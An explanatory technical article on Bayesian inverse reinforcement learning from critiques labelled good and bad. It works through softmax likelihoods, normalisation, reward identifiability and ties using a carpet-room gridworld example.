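# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations labelled good and bad

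## What the method infers and what it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and a program looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. People use inverse reinforcement learning when they cannot write a good reward function by hand, or when they want to study the reward itself, as researchers on animal behaviour do. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic among the existing uses of inverse reinforcement learning.

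The obvious alternative is to copy the expert's actions directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has a few of an expert's routes to learn from. A robot that copies the expert may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it won't have learned what to do at junctions the expert never visited. If it instead learns the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route from those junctions too.

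Most working systems settle on a single estimate of the reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead gives every candidate reward a probability and updates the probabilities from observations of the expert. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) updates them from the expert's feedback on the robot's proposals. The robot proposes a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), and the expert divides it into good and bad stretches.

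### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s,a,s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and T is called the transition function, or the dynamics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in the simplest case it assigns one action to each state.

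The last component of the model is the reward function R, which Ramachandran and Amir, and later Cui and Niekum, define over states alone, as R(s). Many other authors let it depend on the action as well. Ramachandran and Amir used only states because the data usually carry little information about the value of particular actions, and a more complex reward would risk overfitting.

A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.729 now.

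The Q-value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_b Q(s′,b)

The first term is the reward of the agent's current state, which doesn't depend on the action it takes, so actions differ only in the states they lead to. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but when γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

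An action is optimal in a state if no other action has a higher Q-value there. Several actions can tie, so it is useful to define the set of optimal actions, O(s) = argmax_a Q(s,a). A policy is optimal if it chooses from O(s) in every state.

### A robot and a carpet

For example, a robot at a start cell S has three actions. It can cross a carpet cell to the goal (C), go round by two tile cells (T), or wait where it is (W). Every move succeeds, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The owner's preference about the carpet is unknown, and there are three candidate rewards. All three give the start cell and the tiles 0. R1 gives the goal 1 and the carpet 0, R2 gives the goal 1 and the carpet −1, and R3 gives both 0.

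The Q-values come from working backwards from the goal. With the goal at 1, crossing the carpet gives

Q(S,C) = 0 + 0.9 × (R(carpet) + 0.9 × 1)

which is 0.81 when the carpet is harmless and −0.09 when it is worth −1. Going round puts the goal three steps away and never touches the carpet, so Q(S,T) is 0.9³ = 0.729 under both R1 and R2. Waiting uses up a step and leaves the robot at S, free to do whatever is best there. Q(S,W) is therefore 0.9 times the best value available at S: 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 under R1, and 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 under R2.

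| Candidate reward | Q(S,C) | Q(S,T) | Q(S,W) | Optimal at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, carpet harmless | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | C |
| R2, carpet to be avoided | −0.09 | 0.729 | 0.656 | T |
| R3, flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, T and W |

T and W tie under R1 only because of the layout, in which waiting once and then crossing takes exactly as long as going round. The tie under R3 does not depend on the layout. R3 is a flat reward, so every action has the same Q-value and the robot's choices make no difference to what it earns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward "trivial" if all policies earn the same under it.

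A constant reward also makes all policies equally good in a world that never ends, but in this room the episode ends at the goal, so the constant affects which policy is best. With a reward of 1 in every cell, it would be best for the robot to wait at S for ever, and with −1 in every cell, it would be best to take the shortest route to the goal.

### One behaviour, many rewards

The inverse problem runs from right to left in the table. The learner has the states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and some evidence about which actions are optimal, and must infer the reward function R.

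Suppose the expert always goes round by the tiles. R2 explains this behaviour. R3 also fits, but it is uninformative because it sets every reward to zero, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Observing the expert for longer does not remove the degeneracy. Following Stuart Russell, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

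Ruling out the flat reward still leaves many rewards that fit the behaviour. If the goal stays at 1 and the carpet can be worth any number c, crossing beats going round when 0.9 × (c + 0.9) is more than 0.729, which means c is above −0.09. An expert's detour therefore shows only that the carpet is worth −0.09 or less, which could be −0.1 or −50. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the best action unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the same behaviour fits a high reward at any one of three different states.

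Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of how experts behave, the ambiguity does no harm while the learner uses the reward in the environment it came from. They find no such guarantee for a new environment. The carpet room behaves the same way. With c at −0.1 or at −50 the robot takes the tiles, and the owner is content. Add a third tile to the detour and the value of going round drops to 0.656. At c = −0.1 crossing is now worth 0.72, so the robot crosses; at −50 it still goes round. (Their result also supposes that the learner sees the expert's complete policy, which a handful of labels does not provide.)

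### A probability for each candidate

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and weighs them. Write D for the labels collected so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that a candidate R is the true reward before any labels are observed. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the labels if R were the true reward. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability that R is the true reward given the labels. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

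The likelihood expresses an assumption about how the expert behaves. Ramachandran and Amir made an action's probability grow exponentially with its Q-value, and Cui and Niekum used one minus that probability for a bad label. A cruder rule is enough to show how the update works. It gives a label probability 1 if the label is correct under R and 0 if it is not. If the three carpet rewards start at one third each and the expert marks T as good, R1 falls to zero because T is not optimal under it. R2 and R3 rise to one half each because T is optimal under both.

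A learner that had to pick a single reward would now have to choose arbitrarily between "avoid the carpet" and "nothing matters". Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the distribution. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however much of it there is, and any real set of demonstrations is limited, which adds further uncertainty. With a posterior, a planner can choose actions that are acceptable under all the likely rewards, such as going round the carpet, and the learner can choose its next question to help distinguish between those rewards.

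### What the user has to supply

The method must be given the dynamics and the discount factor, because it needs both to compute Q-values. Some methods use sampled transitions instead of an exact model, as Bajgar and colleagues do in continuous environments. Skalse and Abate find that even a small mistake in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

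The carpet example shows why. Crossing is the better choice when c is above −γ(1−γ), so the threshold is −0.09 at a discount of 0.9 but −0.25 at 0.5. An impatient expert with a discount of 0.5 who values the carpet at −0.15 will cross it. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 will then infer that the carpet's value is at least −0.09, which rules out the true value even though the expert chose correctly.

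The user also has to specify the set of possible rewards. The least restrictive choice is a separate unknown number for every state, which makes 64 unknowns in an eight-by-eight grid. The usual alternative is to describe states by features, such as "is carpet" or "is the goal", and to make the reward a weighted sum of them. Cui and Niekum did this in their grid experiments, with between 8 and 48 yes-or-no features per cell. With features, a label about one carpet cell also gives information about every other carpet cell. But if the expert cares about something the features leave out, the set may not contain the right reward, and adding more labels won't fix that.

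The method places a prior over that set. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed limits when the user knows nothing about the task. When most states probably do not matter, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. For planning tasks, with a few valuable goals among many states of low value, they propose a Beta distribution that peaks at both ends of the range. The prior can also include domain knowledge. For a dungeon adventure game, they built a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards.

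Finally, the method needs labels from an expert. The expert watches a trajectory and marks the points where it changes from good to bad or back. These marks divide the trajectory into segments with one label each, and the result is called a critique. A good label means that each action in the segment is optimal, and a bad label means that each action is non-optimal. The expert judges the Q-values of the actions, not the immediate reward of each state. For example, under R2, stepping onto a tile is optimal even though it earns the robot no reward.

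### Why ask for bad labels

Trajectories rarely contain only good or only bad steps. If R2 is true and the robot crosses the carpet, its first step is a mistake, but once it is on the carpet, its best move is to continue straight to the goal. A single label for the whole trajectory would be wrong about one of those steps.

Successful runs on real robots can also contain bad actions. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks while a person stood by to take over. In runs that succeeded after the person stepped in, they found hesitation before an insertion, wrong grasps, and movements in the wrong direction. A training method that stopped giving these stretches full credit for the eventual success raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%. The method also pulled the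 robot towards the person's corrections, so not all of the gain comes from finding the bad stretches. A program located those stretches, whereas Cui and Niekum would ask a person to do it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people can often recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate, for instance in a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Their raters compared pairs of short clips and did not label segments, so the result supports teaching by judgement in general more than it supports good and bad labels. Cui and Niekum give a more everyday example, in which a deployed robot runs into trouble and contacts a remote call centre. The person who answers may not understand the robot's controls and cannot demonstrate anything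 to it.

Segments also take little effort to mark. In Cui and Niekum's grids, trajectories of eight steps needed two division points on average, so about two marks were enough to label eight actions. A program that knew the true reward did the marking, and people may well mark less neatly. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in autonomous driving, where annotators give each segment of a drive a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

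The remaining reason is logical. After the good label on T, the carpet robot could not tell whether R2 or R3 was correct, and more good labels on T would not help. If the expert then marks C as bad, the probability of R3 drops to zero under the strict rule, because everything is optimal under R3, including C. Only R2 remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the condition that the zero reward is consistent with any policy only if the actions the expert never takes could be optimal too. A bad label rules out that possibility, which ordinary demonstrations leave open.

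A bad label usually carries less information than a good one, though. Cui and Niekum acknowledge this, because most states have more wrong actions than right ones, and ruling out one wrong action doesn't rule out the others. If the expert had marked W as bad instead of C, R3 would still have been ruled out, but the label would not have helped distinguish R1 from R2.

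## From Q-values to the probability of a good action

The strict rule in the carpet example gave every label a probability of 1 or 0. If R1 is true and the expert marks T as good by mistake, the probability of R1 drops to zero, and no later label can raise it. The rule also ignores how wrong an action is. Going round by the tiles loses 0.081 in value under R1, and crossing the carpet loses 0.819 under R2, but the rule gives a good label on either action a probability of zero. A softer likelihood gives every action some chance of being labelled good, with a smaller chance for actions that lose more value.

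### Why an exponential

Ramachandran and Amir began with two assumptions about the expert. The expert tries to maximise total reward, so it does not take random actions in order to explore, and its policy stays the same over time. Because the policy is fixed, they could treat each observed state and action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities together. Because the expert maximises total reward, it looks for the action with the highest Q-value in each state. They reasoned that a larger Q-value therefore makes an action more likely, and that this effect is stronger the more they trust the expert to choose well. An exponential has both properties:

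p(s,a) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(αQ(s,b))

The confidence parameter α (other authors call it β, η or c) expresses how much we trust the expert. The normaliser Z makes the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to one. An exponential is always positive, so Q-values can be negative and every action still has a positive probability.

Ramachandran and Amir compared the formula to a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives the probability that a system is in a state with a certain energy. The temperature is 1/α. Low-energy states are more likely in physics, whereas actions with high Q-values are more likely here, so Q corresponds to energy with its sign reversed. At a high temperature the choice is close to random, and at a low temperature the best action is almost certain. Under R2, the probability of T is 0.42 at α = 1, 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.999 at α = 100. *Toward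 Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same model, in which behaviour is fully random when the parameter is zero and approaches the optimal policy as the parameter goes to infinity.

This argument supports some increasing function of Q, but not the exponential in particular, which Ramachandran and Amir chose partly because it is "easy to reason with". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives two derivations of the exponential. In the derivation from economics, the agent adds a random shock to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. At α = 10 the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is larger than the 0.081 gap between C and T under R1, so the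 agent often picks the wrong action. In the derivation from machine learning, the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise expected value plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus is 1/α times the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and the resulting probabilities are again the softmax.

Kang proves that nobody can distinguish these two kinds of agent from any record of their states and actions. When valuing an action, both kinds account for their own future noise or bonuses. Ramachandran and Amir's Q-value instead assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the first step. Their model therefore converts Q-values to probabilities in the same way but uses different Q-values.

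### The carpet room at α = 10

| Candidate reward | p(S,C) | p(S,T) | p(S,W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, carpet harmless | 0.529 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| R2, carpet to be avoided | 0.0002 | 0.674 | 0.325 |
| R3, flat | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Cui and Niekum write that the probability is "exponentially higher" for an action with a larger Q-value. Strictly, the exponential growth is in the odds between two actions. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels Z and leaves

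p(s,a) / p(s,b) = exp(α × [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)])

Under R1, the Q-value of C is 0.081 higher than that of T, which gives odds of exp(10 × 0.081), or 2.25 to 1, in favour of C. Under R2, the Q-value of T is higher by 0.819, about ten times as much, and the odds are 3,600 to 1 in favour of T. The odds depend only on the difference between the Q-values, so those under R1 would be the same if the values were 100.81 and 100.729 instead of 0.81 and 0.729.

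The formula can also be used to recover the gap in Q-values from the expert's choices. If an observer knew that the expert chose C 2.25 times as often as T, dividing the logarithm of 2.25 by α would give the gap of 0.081. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) point out in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when demonstrations include some suboptimal actions, the learner gets a ranking of the actions rather than only the best one, which narrows down the possible rewards.

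Ramachandran and Amir use p as the probability that the expert chooses an action. Cui and Niekum use the same number as the probability that the action belongs to the optimal set O(s). These two probabilities differ when actions tie for optimal. Under R3 all three actions are optimal, so T belongs to O(S) with certainty, but the softmax probabilities are equal and must sum to 1, so T gets only a third.

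With the softmax, if the three rewards start at one third each and the expert marks T as good, their probabilities become 0.19 for R1, 0.54 for R2 and 0.27 for R3. R2 is now twice as probable as R3, whereas the strict rule left them equal. This is reasonable if the expert was free to choose, because under R3 the expert would be indifferent and pick T only a third of the time. Five free choices of T in a row would make R2 34 times as probable as R3. However, an expert who only judges whether T is optimal would always answer yes under R3, so the higher probability of R2 would then come from the formula and not from anything the expert revealed.

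### The sum in the denominator

Unlike the denominator P(D) in Bayes' rule, Z is not the same for every candidate reward, because it contains Q-values.

Ramachandran and Amir gave each observation its own normaliser, but when they multiplied the observations together, they wrote the likelihood as exp(α × the sum of the observed Q-values) over a single constant Z. They absorbed Z into the posterior's normalising constant and remarked that their sampling algorithm needs only ratios between two candidates. The overall probability of the data cancels in such a ratio, but the observations' normalisers, which are sums over actions, do not. Their proof that the sampler converges quickly also omits the normaliser.

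Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the unnormalised exponential an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the 2007 approach. They accepted that a maximum-entropy argument might justify it, but noted that the existing maximum-entropy method did not use Q-values that way. Their own model uses the softmax, which includes the normalising sum. When they tried the original method, it improved only slightly on whichever reward it started from. Either a poor likelihood or a poor sampler could cause this, and they identified the starting point as the most important factor.

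The carpet room shows the problem more directly. Suppose the expert marks T as good and we add a fourth candidate reward function that doubles every number in R1. The goal is then worth 2, and the carpet is still harmless.

| Candidate reward | Q(S,T) | exp(αQ(S,T)), no sum | p(S,T), with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.729 | 1,466 | 0.235 |
| R2 | 0.729 | 1,466 | 0.674 |
| R3 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
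| R1 doubled | 1.458 | 2,150,000 | 0.142 |

Without the sum, R1 and R2 tie, although T is the best action under R2 and a mistake under R1. Doubling R1 makes T a worse mistake, but without the sum, doubled R1 beats R2 by nearly 1,500 to 1 because its goal is worth more. With the sum, R2 ranks first and doubled R1 ranks last.

This bias arises in any world that never ends and has rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. All Q-values reach their maximum when every state is worth Rmax. Without the normalising sum, the likelihood therefore peaks at this flat reward whatever the expert did, and under a uniform prior no candidate can score higher.

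With the sum, a candidate scores well only if the marked action compares well with its alternatives, as Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it. The logarithm of the likelihood makes this precise:

ln p(s,a) = αQ(s,a) − ln Σ_b exp(αQ(s,b))

Kang shows that the logarithm of such a sum lies between its largest exponent and that exponent plus ln(number of actions). So ln p(s,a) equals −α times the difference between the best action's Q-value and that of a, minus a term between 0 and ln(number of actions). For T under R1, the first term is −0.81 and the total is −1.45.

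Most later work includes the sum. Lopes, Melo and Montesano included it in 2009, and Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the version with the sum as Ramachandran and Amir's own likelihood. Cui and Niekum repeat the single constant when they summarise the 2007 method, but their algorithm for choosing questions sums the exponentials over the actions. They need the sum because a bad label has probability 1 − p. For C under R1, the exponential alone is about 3,300, so subtracting it from 1 gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability.

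### Rewards that the softmax cannot tell apart

Adding the same number c to every Q-value in a state multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(αc), so the action probabilities don't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes the ambiguity of the reward to the fact that choices depend only on differences between actions. With α = 10 and Q-values in the hundreds, exp(αQ) is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers, so programs subtract the state's largest Q-value before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

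Labels also carry information only about α times the reward, not about each separately, because doubling the reward doubles every Q-value, which has the same effect as doubling α. For example, the probabilities of C, T and W are 0.716, 0.142 and 0.142 both for doubled R1 at α = 10 and for R1 at α = 20. Once the user fixes α, the labels do carry information about the reward's scale, because a larger reward implies fewer mistakes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same effect for the entropy-seeking agent, whose behaviour becomes less random as its reward grows. A perfectly optimal expert's behaviour would give no information about scale.

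Rescaling the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Lopes and colleagues point out that it changes the likelihood, and with it the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's convergence proof needs small rewards, and they argued that this is no real restriction because rescaling preserves the optimal policy. However, shrinking the rewards changes the posterior unless α is raised by the same factor. Brown and Niekum fix the scale in advance by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1, which also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere.

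#### Potential-based shaping

Quite different rewards can give the same softmax probabilities at every state, even with α fixed. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, produces such rewards. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the first state's potential remains. Every Q(s,a) therefore falls by Φ(s), and because this amount is the same for all actions, the softmax probabilities don't change.

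If the potential in the carpet room is 1 in every cell and 0 after the episode ends, R1 becomes a reward of −0.1 for each cell before the goal and 0 for the goal. The Q-values at S are then −0.19 for C and −0.271 for T and W. Each is 1 lower than before, but the probabilities are still 0.529, 0.235 and 0.235, so no number of labels can show whether the owner values reaching the goal or dislikes every step on the way.

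*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if the learner knows α and all of a softmax expert's choice probabilities, the reward is determined except for two kinds of change. One is shaping. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, which is impossible when the reward depends only on the current state.

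*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the result to agents that discount the future non-exponentially, establishing a modified form of shaping for tasks of limited length. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to entropy-seeking agents with continuous states and actions. In that setting, the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert has no chance of going.

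Using state rewards restricts shaping too, because γΦ(s′) must then have the same average whichever action the agent takes. Kang gives the exact condition: the choice probabilities determine a state reward up to an added constant only if constant potentials are the only ones that pass this test. Whether they are depends on the dynamics. Suppose the robot can only move forwards once it has left S. A potential of 1 on S, the carpet and the first tile, and 0 elsewhere, passes the test, since all three actions at S lead to a cell with potential 1. It turns R1 into this reward:

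| | S | Carpet | First tile | Second tile | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R1 after shaping | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The carpet is now worth −1, as it is under R2, but the robot still prefers to cross it, with the same probability of 0.529. A user who looked only at the carpet's value would wrongly conclude that the robot prefers to avoid it. If the robot could also wait on the carpet, the two rewards would predict different choices there, and labels on that cell could distinguish them.

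According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), if the model of the expert is correct and the environment does not change, the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the true reward. The guarantee does not cover changes to the room. R1 and the shaped reward both fitted the old room perfectly, but they differ if someone moves the furniture so that the robot can step from S straight to the second tile. Under R1, the new route and the carpet are worth 0.81 each. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 0.71 and −0.19, and the softmax favours the new route by about 8,000 to 1.

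Choosing among the equivalent rewards requires something beyond the labels. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Kang proves that fixing one action's reward in each state is enough to determine all the other rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set of equivalent rewards by looking for those with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries.

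In the Bayesian method, only the prior distinguishes between two rewards with identical softmax probabilities. They have the same likelihood for any set of labels, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. A Laplacian prior centred on zero penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, so it favours a reward of −0.1 in each of the four cells before the goal, an absolute total of 0.4, over a single reward of 1 at the goal. A prior that favours few non-zero entries ranks the goal reward higher, and labels from this room cannot change either ranking.

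## Combining good and bad segments in one likelihood

A critique usually contains both good and bad labels, so the likelihood needs a probability for each and a way to combine them. Cui and Niekum start from the set of optimal actions, O(s). Under a candidate reward R, an action either belongs to this set or it doesn't. They use the softmax probability as the chance that it belongs, and one minus the softmax probability as the chance that it doesn't:

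P(a is good in s | R) = P(a ∈ O(s) | R) = p(s,a)

P(a is bad in s | R) = P(a ∉ O(s) | R) = 1 − p(s,a)

If D+ contains every state-action pair in the good segments and D− every pair in the bad ones, the likelihood of all the labels is a product over pairs:

P(D+, D− | R) = Π_{(s,a) in D+} p(s,a) × Π_{(s,a) in D−} [1 − p(s,a)]

The segment boundaries do not appear in this formula. A bad segment of three steps counts as three bad labels, as if the expert had marked each step separately. The order of the labels makes no difference, and a step the expert leaves unlabelled contributes no factor.

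The product treats every pair as independent evidence, so if two trajectories take the same action in the same cell, the label counts twice. That makes sense if the expert makes a fresh choice each time, but an expert who is judging the action will probably repeat the earlier verdict. Unless the labels are noisy, it is safer to keep one factor per pair.

### Why the normaliser must be a sum over actions

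The bad factor 1 − p needs the sum over actions in Z, which keeps p between 0 and 1. A single large constant would not keep p in that range for every reward. For example, the sum is 6,226 under R1 at α = 10. If we used that value for every reward, crossing the carpet would get 0.53 under R1 but a "probability" of 1,743 under doubled R1, and a bad label on it would get −1,742.

A constant would cancel when the learner compares two rewards using only good labels, but a bad label puts it inside a subtraction, where it can't cancel. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) write out the sum over actions in full in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

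The sum also gives the bad factor a simple meaning:

1 − p(s,a) = Σ_{b≠a} exp(αQ(s,b)) / Z

This is the softmax probability of taking any other action. Programs should compute it in this form, by summing over the other actions, because subtracting p from 1 can give zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cui and Niekum set α to 200 in their main experiments, where the simulated expert made no mistakes. At that setting, if an action's Q-value is 0.2 above that of the only other action, 1 − p is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary floating-point subtraction rounds to zero.

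The sum covers every action available in the state, including those nobody demonstrated or labelled. Cui and Niekum's listing of their sampling algorithm includes Q-values only for the labelled pairs, so a programmer who follows it literally will lack some of the Q-values the sum needs.

### Two labels in the carpet room

Suppose each of the three carpet rewards has a prior probability of one third, α = 10, and the expert marks T as good and C as bad. Because the prior is uniform, each posterior probability is the likelihood divided by the total of its column.

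| Candidate reward | Likelihood of "T is good" | Posterior | Likelihood of "C is bad" | Posterior | Likelihood of both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, carpet harmless | 0.235 | 0.19 | 0.471 | 0.22 | 0.111 | 0.11 |
| R2, carpet to be avoided | 0.674 | 0.54 | 0.9998 | 0.47 | 0.674 | 0.67 |
| R3, flat | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.667 | 0.31 | 0.222 | 0.22 |

The strict rule left R2 as the only candidate after these two labels, but the combined likelihood gives it a posterior probability of only 0.67. Raising α to 100 practically eliminates R1 but leaves R3 at 0.18. No value of α would lower R3's probability further, because its flat reward gives each of the three actions a probability of one third at any α.

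Waiting is a mistake under R2, so an expert with that reward would correctly mark W as bad. At α = 10, however, adding this third label lowers the probability of R2 slightly, from 0.669 to 0.661, and raises that of R1 from 0.110 to 0.123. Waiting loses only 0.073 under R2, so the softmax still gives it a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.24 under R1. A correct bad label on a small mistake can therefore lower the probability of the true reward. At α = 100, the same label raises the probability of R2 from 0.82 to 0.87.

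### How much each label counts

Cui and Niekum expected a rival method that collects only demonstrations to learn faster per round than theirs, because good labels usually carry more information than bad ones. The rival did learn faster in the early rounds. The formula shows how large the difference between good and bad labels can be, at least for ruling out the flat reward.

Suppose a state has k actions. The flat reward gives a good label probability 1/k and a bad label probability (k − 1)/k. Since no probability can exceed 1, one good label can multiply the odds of another reward over the flat one by at most k, and one bad label by at most k/(k − 1). Matching the largest possible effect of one good label takes at least ln k / ln(k/(k − 1)) bad labels.

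| Actions in the state | Most a good label can do | Most a bad label can do | Bad labels needed to match one good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.125 | 18.7 |

Cui and Niekum's gridworlds have four actions. In their other test, a robot places an object on a table. The robot has nine actions, because it can move its hand in eight directions or keep it still.

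After ten bad labels and no good ones in a four-action world, the flat reward still has a likelihood of 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056, so no other reward can have a likelihood more than 18 times as high. After ten good labels, another reward's likelihood could be more than a million times as high. Bad labels therefore lower the likelihood of the flat reward slowly under the softmax, although a single one eliminated it under the strict rule.

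These factors are upper limits that real labels often don't reach. In the carpet room, "C is bad" favours R2 over R3 by a factor of 1.5, the maximum for three actions. "T is good" favours R2 by a factor of only 2.0 out of a possible 3, because at α = 10 the softmax still gives waiting a third of the probability.

A bad label can be much stronger evidence against rewards that aren't flat. At α = 100, R2 gives T a probability of 0.9993, so if the expert marked T as bad, the likelihood of R2 would fall to 0.0007. A bad label lowers a reward's likelihood this much only if the reward gave the action a probability close to one. Since the softmax probabilities in a state add up to one, each reward can do that for at most one action there. For any reward, the probabilities of a bad label, added over all k actions, come to k − 1. Most candidates will usually already give a low probability to an action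 picked at random, so the learner gains little information when it is marked as bad.

This is a reason to collect bad labels on the robot's own best attempts. In the critique version of Brown and colleagues' method, the robot follows the optimal policy for the most probable reward so far. Each action it shows then has the highest softmax probability in its state under that reward, so a bad label on it counts against that reward at least as strongly as a bad label on any other action in that state would.

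### When several actions are optimal

Cui and Niekum note that a state can have several optimal actions, but their likelihood reuses Ramachandran and Amir's choice probability, which fits badly when actions tie. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper on reward learning, helps explain why by treating each kind of feedback as a softmax choice from an explicit set of options, with the normaliser summing over that set. Someone who demonstrates a task picks one of the robot's actions, so the probabilities of the actions must add up to one, whereas someone who critiques an action picks one of two labels and may well call every action in a state good.

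When two actions tie for best, each has a softmax probability of at most ½. This is also the highest likelihood a good label on either action can have, even though the label is correct. A bad label on either action is wrong but has a likelihood of at least ½, so the learner can never rule it out by raising α.

The carpet room has a tie like this if the carpet's reward is exactly −0.09, because crossing and going round both have a Q-value of 0.729. Each has a probability of 0.40 at α = 10 and 0.50 at α = 100. If the expert marks C as bad, this reward ought to be ruled out, but its likelihood is only halved.

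The flat reward, R3, is the extreme case. All three actions at S are optimal under it, so an expert should mark all three as good, and the formula gives that critique a probability of 1/27. Marking all three as bad is wrong under any reward, because some action must be best, yet the formula gives that critique a probability of 8/27. With four actions, the all-bad critique would be 81 times as probable as the all-good one.

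Ties between actions are common in grids. When a goal lies up and to the right across open floor, moving up and moving right are equally good. One of the four rewards in Cui and Niekum's object-placing task had equally good actions in several states. Averaged over all four rewards, their method still outperformed both methods it was compared with after about five rounds. They attribute part of its lead over the method based on requesting demonstrations to ties, because that method couldn't collect all the optimal actions in a state. So ties don't stop the likelihood from working, but an average over four rewards doesn't show how much they reduce accuracy.

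#### Two published treatments of ties

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) trained game-playing agents with "right" and "wrong" labels, which they also treated as statements about whether an action is optimal. They give one formula for when any number of actions can be optimal and another for when only one can. Suppose 80% of labels are correct, and C and T have each received one "right". If several actions can be optimal, C and T each have a 0.8 probability of being optimal. If only one can, they have 0.44 each and W has 0.11.

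Griffith and colleagues used the single-action formula in their experiments. To ensure that each state had only one optimal action, as the formula assumes, they subtracted 10 from the reward of each extra optimal action in their versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They could do this because they controlled the games' rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown, so nobody can adjust it in advance to remove ties.

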